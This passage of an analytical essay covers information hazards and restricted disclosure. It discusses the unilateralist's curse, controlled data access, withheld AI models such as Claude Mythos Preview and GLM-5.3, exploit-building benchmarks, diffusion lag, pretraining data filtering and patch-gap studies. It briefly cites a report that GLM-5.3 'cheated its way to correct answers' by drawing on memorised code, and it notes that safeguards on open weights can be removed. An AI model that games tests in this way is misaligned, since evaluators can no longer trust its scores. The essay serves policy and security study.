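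Lewis and colleagues give an earlier example in which the warning was a treaty. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of biological weapons in war. Japan took the ban as a sign that the Western powers thought such weapons were useful, and went on to develop and use them.

Trying to restrict a paper at the last minute can have a similar effect, because anyone who follows the public argument over censoring it learns which result the experts fear most. Few people outside virology would have heard of the ferret experiments if the board had not tried to restrict their publication.

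Staying silent about a danger is risky too, because governments rarely fund defences against threats nobody has told them about. One compromise is to publish the warning and leave out anything that would help someone act on it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that language models greatly improved beginners' scores on biology problems, and acknowledged that this result was a potential attention hazard. The researchers published it anyway because hiding it would have made safeguards harder to develop, but they reported only combined results and omitted operational detail. This approach is reasonable when many officials and companies need to act, but if only three companies can fix a problem, a private letter to them would work as well with less risk.

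### The unilateralist's curse

Even if most scientists make good decisions about publishing, the one with the worst judgement may determine the result. Suppose that n people independently hold the same dangerous finding and that it would be better if nobody published it. Each has a probability p of wrongly deciding to publish. The chance that one of them stays silent is 1 − p. Because they decide independently, the chance that all of them stay silent is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)^n. The chance that somebody publishes is therefore:

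1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of ten people has a 10 per cent chance of making the mistake (p = 0.1), the chance that at least one of them makes it is about 65 per cent. With 50 people, it is more than 99 per cent. For that chance to stay at 10 per cent with ten people, each would have to make the mistake only about 1 per cent of the time.

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this the **unilateralist's curse**. It requires no bad intentions. If everyone honestly estimates the value of publishing, some estimates will be too high and others too low, and the person with the highest estimate publishes. Similarly, the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated what the object is worth.

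The 1939 attempt to keep the fission papers secret failed in much this way, when one French team published. Journals can create the same problem. At least two had rejected the horsepox paper before PLOS ONE accepted it, and one of them, Science, said it did so partly because of the burden of reviewing the paper for possible misuse. Gregory Lewis asked in a 2018 essay whether the paper was a case of the curse. It fits the pattern, but PLOS ONE's own committee had reviewed the risks, and one can't be sure that PLOS ONE made the mistake rather than the journals that rejected the paper.

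Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg proposed several remedies. People who share a finding can discuss it and pool what they know. If they can't talk, each can allow for the curse by publishing only if the case for doing so looks much stronger than seems necessary, as a sensible bidder offers less than her own estimate of an item's value. They can also agree to follow a majority vote or leave the decision to an institution. If ten people vote and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that a majority wrongly votes to publish is about 1 in 7,000.

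That figure depends on their errors being independent. If all ten have read the same misleading paper and there is a 10 per cent chance that they are all wrong, voting still leaves a 10 per cent chance of a bad decision. Scientists also often don't know who else has made the same discovery, and asking around can reveal it.

Deferring to the most cautious person would create the opposite problem. Suppose a finding would save lives and each of ten people has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly objecting to its release. If any one of them can veto publication, the finding has a 65 per cent chance of staying secret. A majority vote avoids both problems better than letting one person decide for everyone, but it requires a group that can meet, keep a secret and persuade its members to accept the result.

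### What secrecy costs

Secrecy can delay the discovery of mistakes. In the botulinum case, other scientists might have found the error in the antitoxin claim earlier if they had been able to study the sequence from the start. A commentary that Lewis and colleagues quote added that it is unethical to hold back competitors for "personal, professional, or commercial motives". An outsider can't easily tell whether a laboratory is withholding data for safety or to keep ahead of its rivals.

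Publication allows criticism but does not guarantee it. In a pilot study of ten papers on AI alignment, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim. Ten papers classified by one person are weak evidence about a whole field, but they are a reason to consider how much scrutiny a paper would actually have received when judging how much is lost by keeping it secret.

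Secrecy also gives power to the people who decide what others may read. In 2012, the board considered the revised H5N1 papers in a closed session, along with classified information. Michael Osterholm, one of the six dissenters, complained in a leaked letter that NIH officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to bring about a reversal. NIH replied that it had planned the meeting to give the new data the most rigorous scientific review possible, according to CIDRAP News' *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies*, published by the research centre that Osterholm directs. David Relman, another dissenter, told CTV News that the concerns in the letter were legitimate.

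Both critics had lost the vote, so their complaint isn't neutral evidence of bias. But NIH had paid for the experiments and was helping to run the review of whether they were too dangerous to publish. Because the meeting was closed, outsiders couldn't check who was right. Scientists whose work such a board restricts face the same problem, because they may not be allowed to see the intelligence used against them.

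Slower defence may be the greatest harm from withholding a finding, and it affects some countries more than others. Countries where H5N1 was circulating had supplied virus samples to international laboratories under an arrangement that was supposed to give them a share of the benefits. If the United States had then kept the results from them, they would have had less reason to send samples again. The WHO meeting concluded that the findings could improve surveillance and might help with vaccines. The six dissenters agreed that cooperation mattered but thought the full benefits were unlikely to come soon. If they were right about the timing, a short restriction would have done little harm to defence.

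### Setting up controlled access

Scientists later created the kind of arrangement missing in 2012, at least for one paper. In October 2025, Science published research by a Microsoft-led team on how DNA-synthesis companies screen orders for dangerous sequences. The team had worked confidentially with screening companies for months so that the companies could improve their systems before the paper came out. The article is public, but the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, controls access to the sensitive data and software.

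The arrangement sorts the material into tiers by how hazardous it is. Researchers who want it must give their identity, institution and purpose. Biosecurity experts review each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement covering the material's use and confidentiality. Microsoft also provided an endowment to pay for the service. The terms allow IBBIS to release material that is no longer dangerous and provide for a successor if IBBIS closes.

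This arrangement deals with the main practical objection raised at the WHO meeting, because a named organisation now has money and a procedure. It is too early to know how well it works. Vetting can establish who an applicant is, but can't prevent an approved reader from passing on a file. The arrangement was also easier than one for H5N1 would have been, because it concerned a single paper, its authors wanted the restriction, and the defenders who most needed the information were a fairly small group of companies.

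*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes a similar system for a much larger body of data. An independent Pathogen Data Board would advise on which data from pathogen research require protection, and approved scientists would analyse the most sensitive data inside secure computing environments. By the paper's own account, these environments would be expensive, partly because users would need enough computing power to train AI models. Another caveat in the paper is that controlled access can work in the long run only if every country with major biological laboratories adopts similar rules. Otherwise researchers could produce the same data wherever the rules are weakest and post them online. Scientists and government have developed rules together before. In the early days of genetic engineering, leading geneticists worked with an expert NIH panel on safety guidelines.

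An access system also needs someone to decide what goes into it. For AI safety research, Navaie proposes leaving each decision to an infohazard review committee that includes at least the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert in the field. If a claim is used to justify releasing an AI system or making policy, a permanent body modelled on the boards that approve medical research on human subjects would decide instead.

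To restrict a finding, the committee would have to describe who could misuse it and how, estimate the likely harm, consider whether other measures would be enough, choose a level of disclosure, and set a date or condition for reconsidering the restriction. A public log would list the committee's members and the type of material withheld, without revealing its content. Anyone could appeal a restriction, and at least half the committee hearing the appeal would have to be new members.

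These rules address much of Osterholm's complaint, because outsiders would know who made a decision and when it would expire. They do less to ensure independence, since the lead researcher sits on the committee and may want to hide embarrassing results or trade secrets, and companies could sometimes replace the outside expert with their own safety staff. The public log could also become an attention hazard, because readers would learn from each entry that someone has found something worth hiding.

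Researchers could also exploit any system that treats dangerous findings differently. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a proposal for one of the main AI conferences, describes how authors might understate a finding's sensitivity, or exaggerate it to avoid releasing their evidence. Under the proposal, reviewers could therefore challenge the classification, and a confidential panel of five to seven people would examine the most sensitive material. If a result were too dangerous even for the panel to see, the authors could mention it as background but could not use it to argue that a model was safe to release, which would remove some of the reward for unnecessary secrecy. But a conference can enforce such a rule only on people who want to publish there, and an author who disagrees with its decision can still put the paper online.

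## Restricting access to an AI model

Readers of a scientific paper learn its method, but an AI company can let people use a model without giving them a copy. They send a request over the internet, the model runs on computers that the company controls, and they get back only the answer. The model's weights stay with the company unless somebody steals them.

### What a developer controls

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can monitor how people use the model, ban those who misuse it, improve the safeguards when someone finds a way around them, and withdraw the model. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights. Anyone who has the weights can copy the model, pass it on, remove its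 safeguards, and run it on private computers where nobody is monitoring its use. As with the 1918 genome, deleting the original would not remove the copies.

Open weights are useful because the developer no longer controls them. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patients' data to another company, and a business can build on one without worrying that the provider will change or discontinue it. Some safety research, including some of AISI's, also requires the weights.

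A developer that is unsure how dangerous a model is can start with a narrower release, as a journal can with a sensitive paper. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. It released the smallest version in February and the largest in November while it watched for misuse.

Keeping a model's weights private contains only that model. Other companies can train their own, just as outside researchers rediscovered the public-key cryptography that GCHQ had kept secret. The first company's announcement also creates an idea hazard by showing other companies that such a model can be built.

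### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced the AI model Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from commercial release, as Chmura describes in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (2026). Through its Project Glasswing programme, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model so they could find and fix flaws in important software.

Most large programs contain vulnerabilities, which are mistakes an attacker could take advantage of. An exploit is the code that does so. Building an exploit is often much harder than finding a vulnerability, because modern software has several layers of protection and an attacker may have to combine several flaws to get through them. Anthropic's model Mythos Preview could find complex vulnerabilities, turn them into the components of an exploit and join these into a complete attack. *Measuring LLMs' ability to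 develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic report, gives this ability as one of the company's main reasons for limiting access to the model.

Anthropic expected rivals to need between 6 and 18 months to build similar models, so it never thought the restriction would contain the capability permanently. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, describes the aim as a head start for defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in that time.

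OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached similar scores on several hacking tests within weeks. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, these scores made the two models look more alike than they were, because both were close to the maximum on many of the tests then in use.

Harder tests showed differences between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later ran both models on ExploitBench, which uses 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each vulnerability, the model must build the most powerful exploit it can, and 16 "flags" mark its progress from triggering the flaw to running arbitrary code. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview captured 57.2 per cent of the flags and GPT-5.5 captured 40.7 per cent, but GPT-5.5 did slightly better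 on a set of difficult hacking puzzles, with 70.5 per cent against 65.6. In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview on simulated attacks against whole networks. Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026) reports that this version outperformed GPT-5.5 and completed one simulation that no model had finished before.

GPT-5.5 was a closed model too, so its release did not give everyone the capability. OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using the models most capable of building exploits. A second company with such a model creates another opportunity for screening to fail or for someone to steal the weights, but N in the risk formula rises much less than it would if anyone could download the model.

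Soon after the April announcement, the security company AISLE gave small open-weight models code containing some of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, and said the models reproduced much of the analysis. If so, attackers could already do part of what Anthropic was trying to prevent. But AISLE had chosen the relevant code for the models, and finding it among millions of lines is a large part of the work. Judging the result also requires knowing how often the same models report flaws in code that has none.

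AISLE, which sells its own AI security system, was claiming by June that the system outperformed Mythos in several tests, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). The article also noted that researchers could already find many of the bugs without such advanced models. This is good reason to think the restriction withheld little from people who only wanted to find flaws. It is weaker evidence about the ability to build exploits, which had worried Anthropic most.

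### The June export restrictions

In June the US government restricted two newer Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to American citizens. Anthropic then suspended Fable 5 for everyone. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 a day after the government acted.

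The restrictions were brief, and a successor, Fable 5.1, was publicly available by September. But the episode showed how much control a closed model allows. One government decision was enough to take a product out of service worldwide, and the company could later restore it. No government, including China's, could have taken GLM-5.2 out of service once people had downloaded it.

South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* (2026) reported that the suspension of Fable 5 had made developers and businesses worry about relying on American AI, which gave Chinese companies an opportunity. When a customer switches to an open-weight model, the original developer can no longer monitor their use. If enough customers switch, restricting a closed model can increase the use of models that nobody can restrict.

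### GLM-5.3

On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model it had trained to find vulnerabilities through practice in controlled environments. Z.ai considered the model capable enough to warrant holding back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. During that time, only selected security partners could use the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai then published the weights.

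Z.ai's temporary restrictions give a very short head start of two weeks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts them with the lasting restrictions at OpenAI and Anthropic, and reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded by warning about open-weight models with advanced hacking skills.

Z.ai compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5, and Anthropic compared it with the older Mythos Preview. Anthropic restricts access to both Mythos models.

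| Test | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's model | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding and confirming flaws) | 84.5% | 83.8% (Mythos 5) | Z.ai |
| ExploitBench (overall score) | 54.4% | 78.0% (Mythos 5) | Z.ai |
| ExploitGym (tasks completed) | 130 | 247 (Mythos 5) | Z.ai |
| ExploitBench (complete exploits) | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 attempts (Mythos Preview) | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's own exploit-building test | 4% of 100 tasks | 6% (Mythos Preview) | Anthropic |

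Z.ai's reported CyberGym and ExploitBench scores come from a Reuters article by Baptista and Chen, who noted that nobody had independently verified them. The ExploitGym result comes from eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Together, these results suggest that GLM-5.3 was about as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws and much worse at turning them into attacks.

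Anthropic's comparison with the older model was much closer, as Kumari reported in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026). In 410 attempts at ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit 12 per cent of the time and Mythos Preview 14 per cent. The difference of six successes could easily be due to chance. Because the benchmark has only 41 vulnerabilities, many of the attempts were repeats, and the 410 attempts provide less information about a model than 410 separate problems would.

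These percentages are far below the 57.2 per cent that CAISI gave Mythos Preview on the same benchmark, because Anthropic counted only complete exploits and CAISI gave credit for each stage. A model can make good progress on most of the vulnerabilities but seldom complete an exploit. Anthropic's count is more relevant to an attacker who needs a working exploit, but CAISI's measure better shows how close a model is to succeeding more often.

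Anthropic's own test was harder still, because success meant taking full control of what a program does next. GLM-5.3 succeeded 4 per cent of the time, while GLM-5.2, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and two other leading open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, never succeeded, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. Even a low success rate may be enough for an attacker who can run a model thousands of times.

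Anthropic has reasons to emphasise the dangers of a free rival. It sells access to closed models, competes with Z.ai for customers, wants more regulation of advanced AI and was considering a stock market listing when it published its results. But the results were also unflattering to Anthropic, since they implied that an open-weight model had nearly matched one of its restricted models in under five months. The admission was less damaging than it would have been in the spring, because Anthropic now had better models to sell.

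Other testers partly support Anthropic's account. In September, CAISI rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The security company Irregular tested it on 13 simulated attacks, based on real incidents, that required planning several dependent steps and recovering from mistakes. It completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, adds that Irregular had seen a similar progression begin in closed models with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, about eight months before GLM-5.3.

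In a separate experiment, Irregular inserted flaws into open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs it examined, the model used code it remembered from training. A model that remembers the original program can find an inserted flaw by looking for what has changed. This does not work for a flaw that was in the program from the beginning, so such tests may overstate how well the model would do against real software. Closed models showed the same behaviour, so memory does not necessarily give GLM-5.3 an advantage in comparisons with them.

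Lee found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (2026) that GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working exploits before users had received the update.

### How far open models lag behind

The **diffusion lag** is the time between when one actor first gains a capability and when it becomes available to many others. For AI models, researchers usually estimate it by finding how much earlier a closed model performed as well as a given open-weight model.

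AISI and CAISI did this for GLM-5.2 in the summer of 2026. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 on an Epoch AI index that combines several hacking tests. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the research firm Lyptus worked with ten security professionals to measure how long hacking tasks take people, then found the task length at which each model succeeded in half its attempts. Other comparisons cover general ability. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the LessWrong forum, used 17 tests of various skills, and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used a single index of overall performance.

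| Estimate | Open-weight model | Ability measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus | Several | Hacking | 5.7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Several | General | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days |

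AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. It gave the models 70 short tasks, each covering a particular skill, with five attempts per task. On these, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. AISI also ran a simulated attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in this attack as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. Open models may therefore lag further behind on long attacks than on single tasks, though AISI treats the simulation results as weaker evidence because it had few simulations. The simulated networks also had no defenders.

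CAISI combined its results into one score and found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6, which agrees with the lower end of AISI's range. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed when measured consistently with AISI's method. Barry's longer estimate doesn't mean that the gap had widened since the summer, because he tested a different model on a different set of tasks.

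The measured lag also depends on the counting rule, because closed models improve in jumps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best closed model scores 40 in January, a new one scores 60 in April, and an open-weight model scores 50 in August. The lag is four months if researchers count from the first closed model that was at least as good as the open one, and seven if they count from the last closed model it has overtaken. Both rules are reasonable, and the three-month difference between them is as large as AISI's whole range.

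The estimated lag also depends on when it is measured. When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, it matched the score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. Raschka calculated that by 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, although neither model had changed. The lag at release is the time defenders had before that model appeared, while the later figure is how far behind someone with only open models is on a given day. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, in which case every estimate based on release dates is too short.

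Public tests probably make open models look better than they are. Developers can train on material that resembles a public test, or a model may have seen the answers. The LessWrong comparison found that open models' lag was about four months longer on tests with secret questions. Measures of general ability also can't replace measures of hacking ability. In the spring, Epoch AI estimated that the lag in general ability had averaged four months since January, which is shorter than Barry's later estimate for hacking.

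These choices also affect whether Anthropic's forecast was right. Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights less than five months after the Mythos announcement. If GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview are nearly equal at building exploits, as Anthropic's results suggest, an open-weight rival arrived sooner than Anthropic's lowest estimate of 6 months. But if Barry's gap of 6 to 7 months is counted back from GLM-5.3's release, GLM-5.3 matched the closed models of January or February and had not yet caught up with Mythos Preview.

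I give Anthropic's test more weight on whether attackers can now build a browser exploit, and Barry's index more weight on hacking ability as a whole. Z.ai trained the model specifically for security work, so the model could easily be further ahead on some of these skills than on others. A government planning its defences should probably assume the shorter lag, because harm begins once attackers can do one useful thing well.

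### Having a model and being able to run it

Publishing a model's weights does not mean that everyone can run it. Kimi K3, one of the largest open-weight models, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models, lists 64 or more specialised chips for running it. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports Mozilla's finding that the best open-weight model that runs on a single server scored 10 points below the leading one on a general index, and the best for a single chip scored 23 points below. The lag for ordinary home users is therefore longer than any of the hacking estimates suggest.

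This barrier keeps out casual users more than organised criminals, who can rent the chips. It is also temporary. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware trail the best AI by a year or less. Open-weight models can also be cheap to run once the hardware is available. AISI estimated that one run of its simulated network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, against $85 with the closed models it compared them to. An attacker with a fixed budget can therefore partly make up for a weaker model by running it more times.

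In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, security researcher Joshua Saxe argues that a weaker model without restrictions can matter more than a stronger one with restricted access. He describes a criminal economy in which different groups break into networks, sell access and collect payments. Few of them are held up by one especially difficult task, so a private AI assistant that helped a little with all of their tasks could change the business more than a model that is brilliant at building exploits but unavailable to them. The argument is strong for ordinary cybercrime, but it applies less to attacks on well-defended targets such as power grids, where the hardest step may well decide whether the attack succeeds.

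A column in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, comes close to the all-or-nothing view. It calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle", compares it to putting a genie back in the bottle, and argues that governments should concentrate on better security. The column is right that American restrictions could not stop a Chinese company from publishing its weights, and that nobody can recall GLM-5.3. But only a few companies have each new level of capability at first. In August, Z.ai's own figures still showed GLM-5.3 well behind Mythos 5 at building exploits. Its release ended containment only for the level of ability it had reached, and the next level remained contained, at least for some months.

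### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A developer can try to prevent a model from learning dangerous material, rather than add safeguards once it is finished. Language models learn most of their facts during pretraining, the long first stage in which they are trained on a huge amount of text. If the developer removes documents about, say, how to make a pathogen more dangerous, there is less for anyone to recover from the weights later.

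Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues at EleutherAI, AISI and other institutions tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. The models were otherwise alike, which made the comparison unusually clean.

The filter first used a list of specialised terms to find documents that might be relevant to biological threats, then used a small language model to check those documents and select which to remove. Most documents never reached the second stage, so filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation needed for training.

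The filtered models did much worse on questions about knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon, but not noticeably worse on unrelated subjects. When the researchers then tried to teach them the missing material, the models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text, roughly the length of 2,000 books. Safeguards that earlier researchers had added to finished models failed after less than a tenth as much training.

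This resistance makes sense, because a model that has learned to refuse still has the dangerous knowledge, while a filtered model would have to learn it. Someone who wanted to restore that knowledge would first have to collect the text and know which parts mattered. Filtering is therefore most useful against beginners, who are least able to do that.

The protection is much weaker if the user supplies the information. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models relevant text, as a search tool would, the models could understand and use it. Filtering removes facts from a model but leaves the ability to read and reason that it needs for other tasks, so a user who already has the right papers can still get help with them. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend combining filtering with other safeguards, although on an open-weight model those are easier to undo than filtering.

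The study used small models by the standards of 2026, and multiple-choice questions are a poor substitute for laboratory work. Neil Rathi and Alec Radford addressed the question of size in *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering* (2026). They removed individual tokens rather than whole documents, so a mostly harmless article could stay in the data without its few sensitive passages. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of increasing size. Filtering tokens harmed the models' knowledge of related subjects less than filtering documents did, and it became more effective as the models grew. Their largest filtered model was about as good at medicine as an unfiltered one trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation.

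That is encouraging, but the largest models tested were still far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Medicine is also a broad subject with a distinctive vocabulary, so a narrow dangerous topic may be harder to separate from the legitimate science around it. Filtering also takes knowledge away from everyone. A vaccine researcher who downloads a filtered model loses the same facts as a terrorist, while a company with a closed model could check who she is and give her an unfiltered version.

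Filtering is a much less promising way to limit hacking ability. A developer can remove articles about a virus and still have a good general-purpose model, but the skill of finding flaws in software is hard to separate from the skill of writing it. Removing documents from pretraining also can't take away what a model learns afterwards by trial and error. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributed all the improvement to later training, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success. To keep such a model from becoming good at exploits, Z.ai would also have had to leave security tasks out of that training, and even then the model might have learned some of the skill from ordinary programming.

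Before paying for training, a developer also has to decide whether to filter the training data, and filtering brings little commercial benefit. If one company publishes a filtered model and another publishes an equally capable unfiltered one, anyone looking for the missing knowledge will download the second.

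## What a delay is worth

Defenders had less than five months between the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. In the worked example of delay, containment did much more good when it gave people time to finish a defence. A head start of a few months in software likewise protects people only if they use it to repair their systems.

### From a head start to a repaired system

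To repair a software flaw, someone has to find it, the program's developers have to write and test a fix, and the people who run the program have to install it. Until they do, the flaw remains just as useful to an attacker.

For a single flaw, the times for the three steps add up. With thousands of flaws, people can work on all three steps at once, and the slowest step limits how many repairs they finish. Suppose, with invented numbers, that defenders can find 1,000 serious flaws a month, developers can fix 100 and users can install 500 fixes. After five months, defenders have found 5,000 flaws, but users have closed only about 500. A model that found twice as many flaws would not change that. Users would close about 1,000 if developers could write fixes twice as fast, or if the head start were twice as long.

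Which flaws developers fix also matters. If attackers would eventually find 1,000 of the 5,000 flaws and developers pick 500 to fix at random, they will fix only about 100 of the flaws attackers would find. If they could tell which flaws attackers would find, they could fix 500 of them. In its June review of the evidence on Mythos Preview, Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws probably came mostly from sorting them, because it raised fewer false alarms than earlier models and judged severity better.

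### Adaptation buffers and resilience

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member now at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, made the general argument for using such intervals in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025). A new AI capability is at first so expensive that only a few companies can build it, but the cost then falls until many others can. She calls the time in between an **adaptation buffer**. She thinks stopping the spread for good would require governments to control computing in increasingly intrusive ways, and she would rather they used the buffer to prepare for a time when almost anyone can use the capability.

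In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more critical of restrictions. They argue that limits on who can have powerful AI are hard to enforce, because many people know how to build it, and that they concentrate AI in a few companies, so that one failure or theft can affect everyone. They prefer **resilience**, the ability of a society to withstand attacks and recover from them. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, so they would put the defence in email filters and browsers rather than in the model.

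Toner, Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree about where the effort should go. The main objection to all three is that some harms leave no time to adapt. Companies can learn from the first victims of new ransomware, but a pathogen might spread around the world before anyone has a vaccine. Toner can answer that the buffer exists so that people can prepare before the capability spreads. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that some defences, such as screening DNA orders, work whichever model an attacker has. Both answers hold if defenders recognise the danger early and the buffer gives them enough time. Otherwise, someone has to lengthen the buffer by restricting access.

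Software is a favourable test for adaptation, because a fix costs almost nothing to copy and society can survive most attacks.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

In mid-June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, reviewed the company's figures for open-source software, whose code anyone can read. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 projects and made 23,019 findings, and it estimated that 6,202 of them were serious. It had reported 1,596 flaws to the developers of 281 projects, who had patched 97 of the flaws, or about 6 per cent.

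The count was taken early, when many of these reports were probably only a few weeks old and still within the usual 90-day deadline for a fix. But there were too few people to handle them. Someone has to read each report and decide whether the flaw is dangerous, and the lead developer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, said the rate of reports had doubled in a year. In March, the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants from AI and software companies to help open-source developers cope. Anthropic's Project Glasswing offered up to $100 million in credits for using its model, so much more funding was offered for finding flaws than for the people who had to deal with them.

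Large companies fared better. The Center for AI Safety's *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of “Hackpocalypse”* reported in October that Microsoft had issued its largest update ever, which fixed more than 1,400 flaws, many of them apparently found with Claude's help.

Public counts of vulnerabilities rose quickly too. Epoch AI found that serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 large organisations were 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. By late October, the number found worldwide in 2026 was on course to be roughly double the previous year's record, according to The Journal's *Websites around the world go dark after critical security flaws exposed*. Developers often disclose a flaw when they release its fix, so a rise in disclosures is partly a rise in repairs and doesn't measure how much danger has grown. Epoch AI also warned that the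 spring increase might be due as much to greater spending as to a better model.

Some evidence suggests that defenders can run short of flaws to find. In curl, which developers had already checked heavily with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. If other important programs reach that state, a stronger model will help an attacker much less.

### The patch gap

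Publishing a fix helps attackers as well as users, because anyone can compare the new code with the old to look for the mistake. The patch gap, the time between when a fix is published and when users receive it, was tolerable when specialists needed weeks to work out an attack. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, 16 of 25 vulnerabilities took a month or more to exploit.

In a study published in June 2026, Anthropic's security team measured how much AI shortens that time. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours, not weeks, to build exploits* reports that the team gave six Claude models 18 published fixes for part of the Firefox browser and information about 21 repaired flaws in Windows. One of them, Mythos Preview, produced eight working Firefox exploits in about twelve hours. It had the first within an hour, 18 days before users would have received the corrected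 version. The next-best model, Opus 4.8, produced two. On Windows, only Mythos Preview built complete attacks. It built eight, at an average cost of about $2,000 each. Microsoft's automatic service takes seven days to get an update to 90 per cent of registered devices.

In an October study, Epoch AI tested whether an attacker with modest resources and no access to Mythos could do the same. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) summarises the results. For each of six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, the researchers gave GLM-5.3 only information that was public at the time and up to 48 hours to build a webpage that could read a visitor's files. It succeeded against all six, for about $1,000 each.

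The $1,000 covers only the final attack on each version. Epoch AI had already spent more than $100,000 on experiments and preparation, and a similar sum spent on attacking Google's Chrome browser produced no successful attack. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also needed a second flaw that nobody had published. Epoch AI reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, so later attacks of this kind should be harder. Neither study involved real victims, whom an attacker would have to reach unnoticed.

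Meanwhile, Mozilla had moved from monthly to weekly minor updates. If fixes become public at random times, an attacker needs two days to build an exploit, and every user updates at the next release, then monthly releases leave users exposed for an average of about 13 days per fix. Weekly releases cut the average to under two days, about a seventh as long. The attacker would still have an exploit before the release for about 70 per cent of fixes, which is a failure on the all-or-nothing view. The real reduction in exposure is smaller, because some fixes wait for more than one release and some people put off updating.

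### The PHP flaws

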